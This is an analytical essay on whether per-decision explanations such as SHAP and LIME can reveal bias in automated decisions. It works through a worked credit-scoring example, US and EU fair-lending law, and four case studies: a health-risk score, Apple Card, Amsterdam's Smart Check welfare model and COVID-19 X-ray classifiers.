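Suppose the bank's model calculates a risk score by adding up a separate amount for each of five features, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.75. An applicant scores 0.78. For a model like this, the usual simplified SHAP value for a feature is the applicant's amount minus the average amount in the baseline group. The table uses two baselines: everyone who applied, and people the bank only just approved.

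| Feature | Applicant | All applicants | Narrowly approved | SHAP value, all applicants | SHAP value, narrowly approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.26 | +0.15 | −0.01 |
| Debts | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.20 | +0.11 | −0.01 |
| Loan length | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.13 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Postcode | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| Time in job | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
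| Total | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.74 | +0.38 | +0.04 |

To write the letter, the bank drops the features that did not raise the score, ranks the rest and converts the top few into reason codes. Suppose it gives up to three reasons. If it compares the applicant with all applicants, the letter lists missed payments, debts and loan length. If it compares the applicant with those it narrowly approved, the letter lists area of residence and time in present job. The two letters share no reasons, although both come from correct calculations for the same model and person. The first explains why this applicant looked riskier than a typical one, and the second explains why the bank refused this applicant but approved others with similar scores.

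The official commentary on Regulation B accepts both comparisons. One method it describes compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people at or slightly above the passing score, and another uses the average for all applicants. It also accepts other methods that produce substantially similar results. The commentary forbids lenders from leaving out a principal reason, but in this example the baseline determines whether postcode looks like one.

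The bank can get a more complete answer by querying the model. If it changes one feature at a time to the average for all applicants, the score falls to 0.63 for missed payments, 0.67 for debts, 0.72 for loan length and 0.74 for postcode. Any one of these changes would have got the applicant the loan. Changing time in job gives a score of 0.76, and the applicant would still be refused. The bank could give the first four features as its reasons, and the results would also be the kind of information that the Court of Justice suggested.

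When features overlap, the bank should add up the SHAP values of those that share a reason code before it ranks them. If the model had five measures of late payment, each with a SHAP value of 0.03, each would rank below postcode at 0.04. A letter with three reasons could then omit late payment, even though the five measures together contributed 0.15, more than any other factor.

SHAP is better suited than LIME to giving applicants and regulators reasons for a refusal. With default settings, tabular LIME compares the range that each of the applicant's values falls in with the other ranges in the training data, so a lender cannot simply choose narrowly approved applicants as the comparison. LIME also did little better than chance when Blattner and colleagues tested explanations of refusals. Unless LIME did much better on the lender's own model, the lender would struggle to defend LIME's top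 features as the accurate, principal reasons.

### A true reason that reveals nothing

Suppose the bank accurately tells the applicant that area of residence counted against them. This satisfies the commentary, which requires a lender to disclose a factor even if its connection with creditworthiness isn't obvious. The lender need not explain how or why the factor counted. The applicant still cannot tell whether the postcode is a proxy for ethnicity, because the letter contains no information about the area's other residents or how the bank treated them.

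In the earlier example of 200 applicants, the bank refused 40 people in group A and 58 in group B. Suppose postcode appears in 4 of the letters to group A (10%) and 29 of the letters to group B (50%). Anyone who read all 98 letters and knew each person's group would want to investigate. But each applicant receives only one letter, which looks the same in either group.

Even people who see several cases can miss a proxy. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, some participants justified the model's use of women's colleges by saying they were poor colleges. A regulator could collect every letter a lender sends to applicants, but US lenders generally aren't allowed to ask about race outside mortgage lending, so the regulator would often have to estimate applicants' groups from their names and addresses.

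### The argument from non-discrimination law

Under EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with others, unless the rule has an objective justification. An explanation of one refusal does not include the comparison between groups that this definition requires, so even a perfectly faithful explanation cannot establish that the model is free of indirect discrimination. In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022) examined whether these methods can meet the legal definitions and concluded that they are often useful, but that nobody should rely on them alone to guarantee fair outcomes in high-stakes decisions.

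A bank can also influence which reasons appear in its letters by choosing the baseline against which it compares applicants. If it wanted to keep postcode out of the letters, it could compare everyone with the average applicant and list only three reasons, without misreporting any numbers. A regulator that accepted the letters as evidence of fairness would be relying on a choice made by the company it was investigating.

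A faithful explanation showing that ethnicity itself raised someone's risk score is strong evidence of direct discrimination, even without group statistics. But the absence of ethnicity from an explanation is weak evidence of equal treatment, especially when the model never received ethnicity as an input.

#### Disparate impact after the 2026 rule

The closest US equivalent of indirect discrimination is disparate impact. From 1977, Regulation B supported an "effects test", under which a neutral lending practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need and that no less harmful practice could reasonably meet that need as well.

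The CFPB removed the effects test in its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July 2026. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for such a test. The CFPB mainly argued that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, but lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has found in other discrimination laws. It accepted that congressional reports from the 1970s support the effects test, but gave the statute's wording more weight. It was also concerned that fear of liability might lead lenders to consider race or sex when designing their policies.

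Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, and many objectors argued that the test was especially important for detecting discrimination by AI. One industry group replied that lenders already have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy borrowers. This reply is weak when a model makes mistakes, because a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

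A lender can still violate the Act by designing or applying a neutral feature as a proxy to intentionally favour or harm a protected group. SHAP can help show that a model uses postcode, but it can't show why the lender included it. Explanations are therefore less useful as evidence under the new rule than under the old one, when a regulator could combine them with a gap in approval rates and ask the lender to justify the feature.

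Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington, D.C. to overturn the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association filed a second lawsuit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

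NCLC points out that disparate-impact claims remain available for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015, and for other credit under some state laws. New York's financial regulator has written to lenders to remind them of this. But the compliance site FindKnowDo reports in *OCC Drops "Disparate Impact" Oversight* that the OCC, a federal regulator, has stopped looking for disparate impact when it examines national banks.

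Better Markets (2026) wants Congress to write disparate-impact analysis into law. It argues that AI models discriminate largely through proxies and that this analysis is "often the only way to detect that discrimination". The evidence on proxies supports the group's point. Refusal letters will not replace the information lost if lenders stop comparing groups.

### Correcting errors and contesting decisions

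Supporters of individual explanations can accept all of this and reply that the letters serve another purpose, which is to help applicants challenge decisions. The Court of Justice linked the right to an explanation with the right to contest an automated decision, which someone can hardly do without knowing what it was based on. US applicants can use the reasons they receive to look for mistakes in their credit records and dispute any they find.

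Suppose the applicant who scored 0.78 never missed a payment, but a credit bureau mixed up their file with someone else's. If a clean record adds only 0.04 to the score instead of 0.25, the correct score is 0.57 and the bank should approve the loan. A letter that lists missed payments gives the applicant a reason to check the file. With the narrowly approved group as the baseline, the letter would list only postcode and time in job, and the applicant might never discover an error they could correct. Although that baseline exposes the possible proxy, this risk is another reason to test several features directly.

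When a bureau wrongly lists 20 good payers as defaulters, group metrics may miss the mistake because they can rest on the same faulty records. Letters to those 20 people could prompt some of them to get their records corrected, and the bank could then retrain its model on better labels.

Reasons for individual decisions may be particularly valuable when lenders use new kinds of data. *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026), an article in International Banker, describes models for people with little credit history that reduce a year of bank transactions to measures such as average income, how much it varies and how often the account was overdrawn. A self-employed person who learns that variable income counted against them can point to savings that the model may not have taken into account.

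Applicants need time and knowledge to challenge a decision, and a successful challenge usually changes that decision but not the model. If the explanation cites an accurate postcode, the applicant also has nothing to correct. But complaints can lead a regulator to compare outcomes across groups, as happened when customers accused Apple Card of offering women lower credit limits.

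## How bias came to light in four systems

Bias can come to light without complaints. For example, researchers used a hospital's records to find bias in a US health-risk score. Patients could hardly have complained about the score, because many people did not know that hospitals used such software.

### A health score that predicted costs

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide who gets a place. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used model at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

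The model used a year of each patient's insurance claims to predict their total medical costs in the following year. The data included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider whether it would help those who scored above the 55th.

The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. They asked whether patients with the same score were equally ill, whatever their race:

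average illness (white patients with score R) = average illness (Black patients with score R)

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

To estimate how this affected selection, the researchers simulated a fairer list. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the next two people to swap were equally ill. The share of Black patients on the list rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

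Black patients were much sicker on average than white patients, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2, and the hospital should have selected them even more often than it did. An auditor who compared only selection rates might have concluded that the model favoured them. They made up 11.9% of the records but 17.7% of the people above the cut-off, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to get on the list.

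#### The wrong target

The model predicted costs, as its maker had designed it to do. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so a score meant nearly the same cost for either group. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients. The researchers suggest several reasons, including poor access to transport, less trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicts these costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

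The researchers tested this by training three new models that differed only in the target they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Target | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

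Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients. It also made the model better at identifying sick patients, though worse at identifying expensive ones.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those among them with the worst predicted health.

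The model's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper came out, they were still working to include the change in a future version.

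New York's financial and health regulators also wrote to the manufacturer's parent company, UnitedHealth Group. FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reports that they told the company to either show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes their objection that relying on past spending favours white patients, who have had better access to care.

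*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) offers a partial remedy for owners who have no better target available. The researchers trained a simple and a complex model to predict costs from the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, then tested how well each identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year. They concluded that leaving out some inputs can make a model fairer and more accurate about need. A likely reason is that some inputs improve a prediction of cost by showing who has good access to care, which is little help in predicting who is ill.

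#### What LIME might have added

Popoola and Sheppard cite this study as a success for feature attribution and write that it used SHAP to trace the disparity. This seems to be a mistake, because the study's main text reports no SHAP analysis. The researchers found the bias by comparing patients' health and found its cause by comparing costs and changing the target.

For a typical patient, LIME would probably have given large weights to past costs and to diagnoses that lead to expensive treatment. Race would not have appeared, because it was not an input to the model. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) similarly argues that explanations of this model in general would highlight cost but not the unequal access to care behind it.

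If a single explanation had shown a doctor that low past spending was pulling down the score of a patient they knew to be very ill, the doctor could have asked why spending counted at all. Averaging explanations by race would probably have hidden this clue. Black patients' average costs were higher than white patients' ($8,442 against $7,540), so past costs would probably have seemed to raise their scores. The manufacturer already knew the model's target, so it did not need an explanation method to discover it.

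### Apple Card

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. That November, a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple then described a similar difference in his own marriage. The entrepreneur complained that the bank relied on an algorithm its customer service agent could not explain. Within days, the bank reviewed both women's files and raised their limits to match their husbands'.

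The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated. According to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), staff read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, questioned both companies and analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who had applied between the card's launch and the first complaints.

The main statistical method was regression, which can compare women and men who have similar credit records. Suppose a bank gives a limit of $4,000 to everyone with a short credit history and $10,000 to everyone with a long one. If half the women and a quarter of the men have short histories, the average limit is $7,000 for women and $8,500 for men. The raw gap is $1,500, but a regression that controls for credit history will estimate the effect of sex as zero.

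The Department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. It found no evidence of deliberate discrimination and no violation of the rules on disparate impact.

The Department also asked the bank to explain its decision about each person who had filed a discrimination complaint. The bank identified factors such as credit score, income, debts and missed payments, and the Department judged them lawful and consistent with the bank's policy. Many of the couples had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal credit limits. But the partners typically had different credit scores, and sometimes only one of them was named on the mortgage or had held several credit cards.

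This is strong evidence that the bank did not give women worse terms than men with the same records. The sample was large, and the regulator had the bank's real decisions instead of a simulation. The evidence is weaker on whether those records are a fair basis for lending. In the example above, women might have shorter credit histories because couples often put the mortgage in the husband's name. Credit history would then be partly a proxy for sex, and controlling for it would hide the gap that a critic cares about. The Department acknowledges that credit data can reflect past discrimination. Its report does not give the raw gap between women and men or the regression's estimates, so outsiders cannot check how much the result depended on controlling for credit history.

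Cickovic and Serafino use Apple Card to illustrate the limitations of attribution methods, writing that women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles. An investigation found no such pattern, so the card is a poor example of hidden bias.

The Department did criticise the companies' customer service and lack of transparency. US law required the bank to give reasons for refusing a card, but not for offering a low limit, so the people who complained had little explanation for the decision. Customers also had to wait six months to appeal. The bank dropped that rule soon after the complaints and later published an account of the data it used. In June 2020, it began giving some refused applicants step-by-step advice on how to qualify. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had succeeded.

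The Department does not mention LIME, so LIME's likely contribution is again an inference. An explanation of each spouse's credit limit might have shown that a long record of mortgage payments raised one limit and a thin credit file lowered the other. Faithful explanations could have answered some of the complaints in November 2019. Copying the husband's mortgage record into the wife's application and checking how her limit changed would have given a more direct answer.

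The regulator could not have answered its question with LIME, though. It found that the bank had a programme to keep prohibited characteristics out of the model, so sex would not have appeared in a LIME explanation. Answering the question required comparing a large number of women and men.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew about the danger of bias before it built its model. A Dutch government algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, describes how the city tried to build a fairer system.

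When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application needs investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of their investigations. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to decide which applications needed investigation. It hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of applications with errors.

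The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which works out a separate contribution for each feature and adds these contributions together, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features, so people can see exactly how it reached a score. Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

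The training labels were less satisfactory. They came from about 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that deciding which cases had been worth investigating was partly subjective. More than half of the cases were labeled as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

#### Testing before launch

In 2022, the city ran Smart Check on about a year of recent applications. Staff then reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports later obtained the results for each group and published them in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The table shows Lighthouse's figures for the original model.

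| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By most of these measures, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse. But its flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants. The measures disagree because staff labelled a larger share of non-Dutch applications as deserving investigation, about 60% compared with 47% of Dutch ones, as the figures imply. If staff were too quick to see problems in non-Dutch applications, some of the flags counted as correct were mistakes, and the table understates the bias.

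The city wanted to share the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it decided to equalise the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged. On that measure, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

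#### Correcting the model

To correct the bias by nationality, the city gave less weight in the training data to records of non-Western applicants who had deserved investigation, and more weight to records of those who had not. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants.

Reweighting made the model even more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and it widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often a flag was wrong. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that the correction did not guarantee fairness for people who belonged to two groups at once, such as migrant women. The objection is sound, since migrants as a group can have the same rate as everyone else even if the rate is high for migrant women and low for migrant men.

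An advisory council that included welfare recipients had persuaded the city to use fewer features, but in March 2022 it still called on the city to abandon the experiment. The council argued that using an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

#### The live pilot

The city went ahead with a pilot in 2023, in which Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public list of government algorithms, dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. Smart Check led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

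The bias also changed direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports attributed the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low, which the city could easily have raised, but found the change in bias harder to explain.

Chance may partly explain this result. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher would mean it wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women. With 800 people in each group, the chi-squared statistic would be about 2.0, too low to rule out chance. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative difference would just reach significance. Even so, the pilot gave the city no reason to believe that its correction had worked on new applicants.

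Some of the team wanted about another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions it had found to be biased in its own test. The register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry still includes the claim that the model treats people more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

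Smart Check is a useful test of what explanations can contribute because anyone with the model could see each feature's exact contribution, which LIME could only have approximated. The investigators still had to compare error rates between groups to find the bias. The exact contributions might have helped the city see which features reweighting had affected, and therefore which ones carried information about nationality.

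The pilot shows an even clearer limit, though this too is an inference. The city used the same reweighted model before and during the pilot, so LIME would have given any given application the same explanation both times, apart from random noise. Yet the model's errors fell evenly on Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in one test and unevenly in the other. Either the applications or the way staff judged them had changed, and an explanation of the model includes neither.

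### COVID-19 chest X-ray classifiers

In 2020, many researchers published neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee tested whether such networks were really detecting the disease.

These were research models rather than deployed ones. DeGrave and colleagues trained their own networks, copying the design and data of the published ones. In an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave called clinical use of the published models "rare or nonexistent". Several hospitals did install one of them, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

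DeGrave and colleagues became suspicious because most of the published studies had taken all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another. They built a dataset of the same kind, with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as how they labelled or cropped images, would separate positive from negative perfectly, so a network could score well by recognising the source.

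#### Finding the shortcuts

The researchers first tested the networks on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain, and the networks lost half their predictive performance. Simpler models had the same problem, so the networks' complexity did not explain the drop. A difference in labelling did not explain it either, because the problem remained when models were tested only on patients whose X-rays showed signs of COVID-19 that a radiologist could see.

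This showed that something was wrong but didn't identify the cause. To find it, the researchers made attribution maps with Expected Gradients. The method starts from an image of a patient without COVID-19, gradually changes it into the image to be explained, and adds up how strongly the network's output responds to each pixel along the way. It then averages the results over many starting images.

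The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should. But they often highlighted the letters that hospital staff place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, and the style of these letters differed between the two sources. The maps also highlighted image corners, the diaphragm and the shoulders. Radiologists do not normally look for COVID-19 in these places.

The researchers then trained a generative adversarial network to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The network altered the lungs, which suggests the images contained real signs of disease, but it also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. These altered images reliably changed the classifiers' predictions.

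Finally, the researchers tested the suspected shortcuts by editing X-rays. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, then compared the effect with that of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size.

| Edit | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Give the negative image the positive image's marker | +13.85 | 0.005 |
| Give the positive image the negative image's marker | −5.63 | 0.001 |
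| Move a negative image's shoulders to the top corners | +6.57 | 0.005 |

An increase of 13.85 in the log odds multiplies the odds by about a million, even though the letter that caused it has nothing to do with the patient's lungs. These results are for individual images, so they do not show the average effect of a marker. But they are strong evidence that the networks used the markers, because random patches rarely had as large an effect.

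DeGrave and colleagues also warned that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut if both hospitals share it. For example, their networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays in either dataset. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network could use sex as a clue and still perform well at the second. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

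The researchers had no deployed system to correct, so they recommended that developers of future systems collect and process training images in the same way as the images the model will be used on. They also suggested predicting something closer to what a radiologist sees, such as how severe the visible signs are.

#### Would LIME have found them?

DeGrave and colleagues did not report using LIME, so it can only be inferred that LIME might have found the side markers. Its success would have depended on how the software divided the image into patches. If a patch contained a white letter and some of the dark background, filling it with its average colour would remove the letter, and the patch could get a large weight. If the patch fitted the letter exactly, the same fill would leave the letter visible, and the patch would get almost no weight.

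The shoulders would have been harder to interpret. LIME could have highlighted them, but a reader might have thought the model was using the patient's anatomy and not realised that it was using the shoulders' position in the frame.

LIME would probably miss shortcuts that affect a whole image, such as sharpness or a sepia tint, because the signal is not in any one patch. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports a search for such signals, using networks that each respond to one kind of clue. If one of these networks could separate positive images from negative ones, the dataset contained that clue. The search found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled.

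Janizek told the Allen School that a system might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems became clear only across many.

### Comparing the four cases

| System | Kind of bias | First warning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-risk score | Skewed label | Researchers' analysis of hospital records | How ill Black and white patients with the same score were |
| Apple Card | Unequal decisions, alleged but not confirmed | Customers' complaints | Regression on nearly 400,000 applications |
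| Smart Check | Unequal errors | The city's own tests | Error rates by group, before and during the pilot |
| COVID-19 classifiers | Spurious signals | The sources of the training images | Tests on other hospitals' images, attribution maps and edited X-rays |

Attributions helped expose a bias only in the X-ray classifiers, where some of the signals were visible marks that plainly had nothing to do with disease. Even there, the researchers already suspected a problem, and they edited the images to confirm what the maps suggested. The bank's reasons for individual Apple Card decisions helped the regulator check particular complaints.

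In the other three cases, investigators needed to know people's race, sex or nationality to reach their conclusions. For two of the systems, they also needed a better measure of the truth than the model's own output. For the health score, this was how ill the patients were, and for Smart Check, it was whether a second investigation found anything wrong. An outside auditor who could query the model but lacked these records could have run LIME many times and still learned little about either bias.

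Four chosen cases cannot show how often explanations succeed. These four have unusually good public records, and systems with such records tend to be those that attracted researchers, journalists or a regulator. If an engineer uses LIME to find a leaked ID number and deletes it before launch, there is usually no scandal or report, so such successes are easy to miss. Failures are also easy to miss, because a bias that an explanation did not reveal may still be undiscovered.
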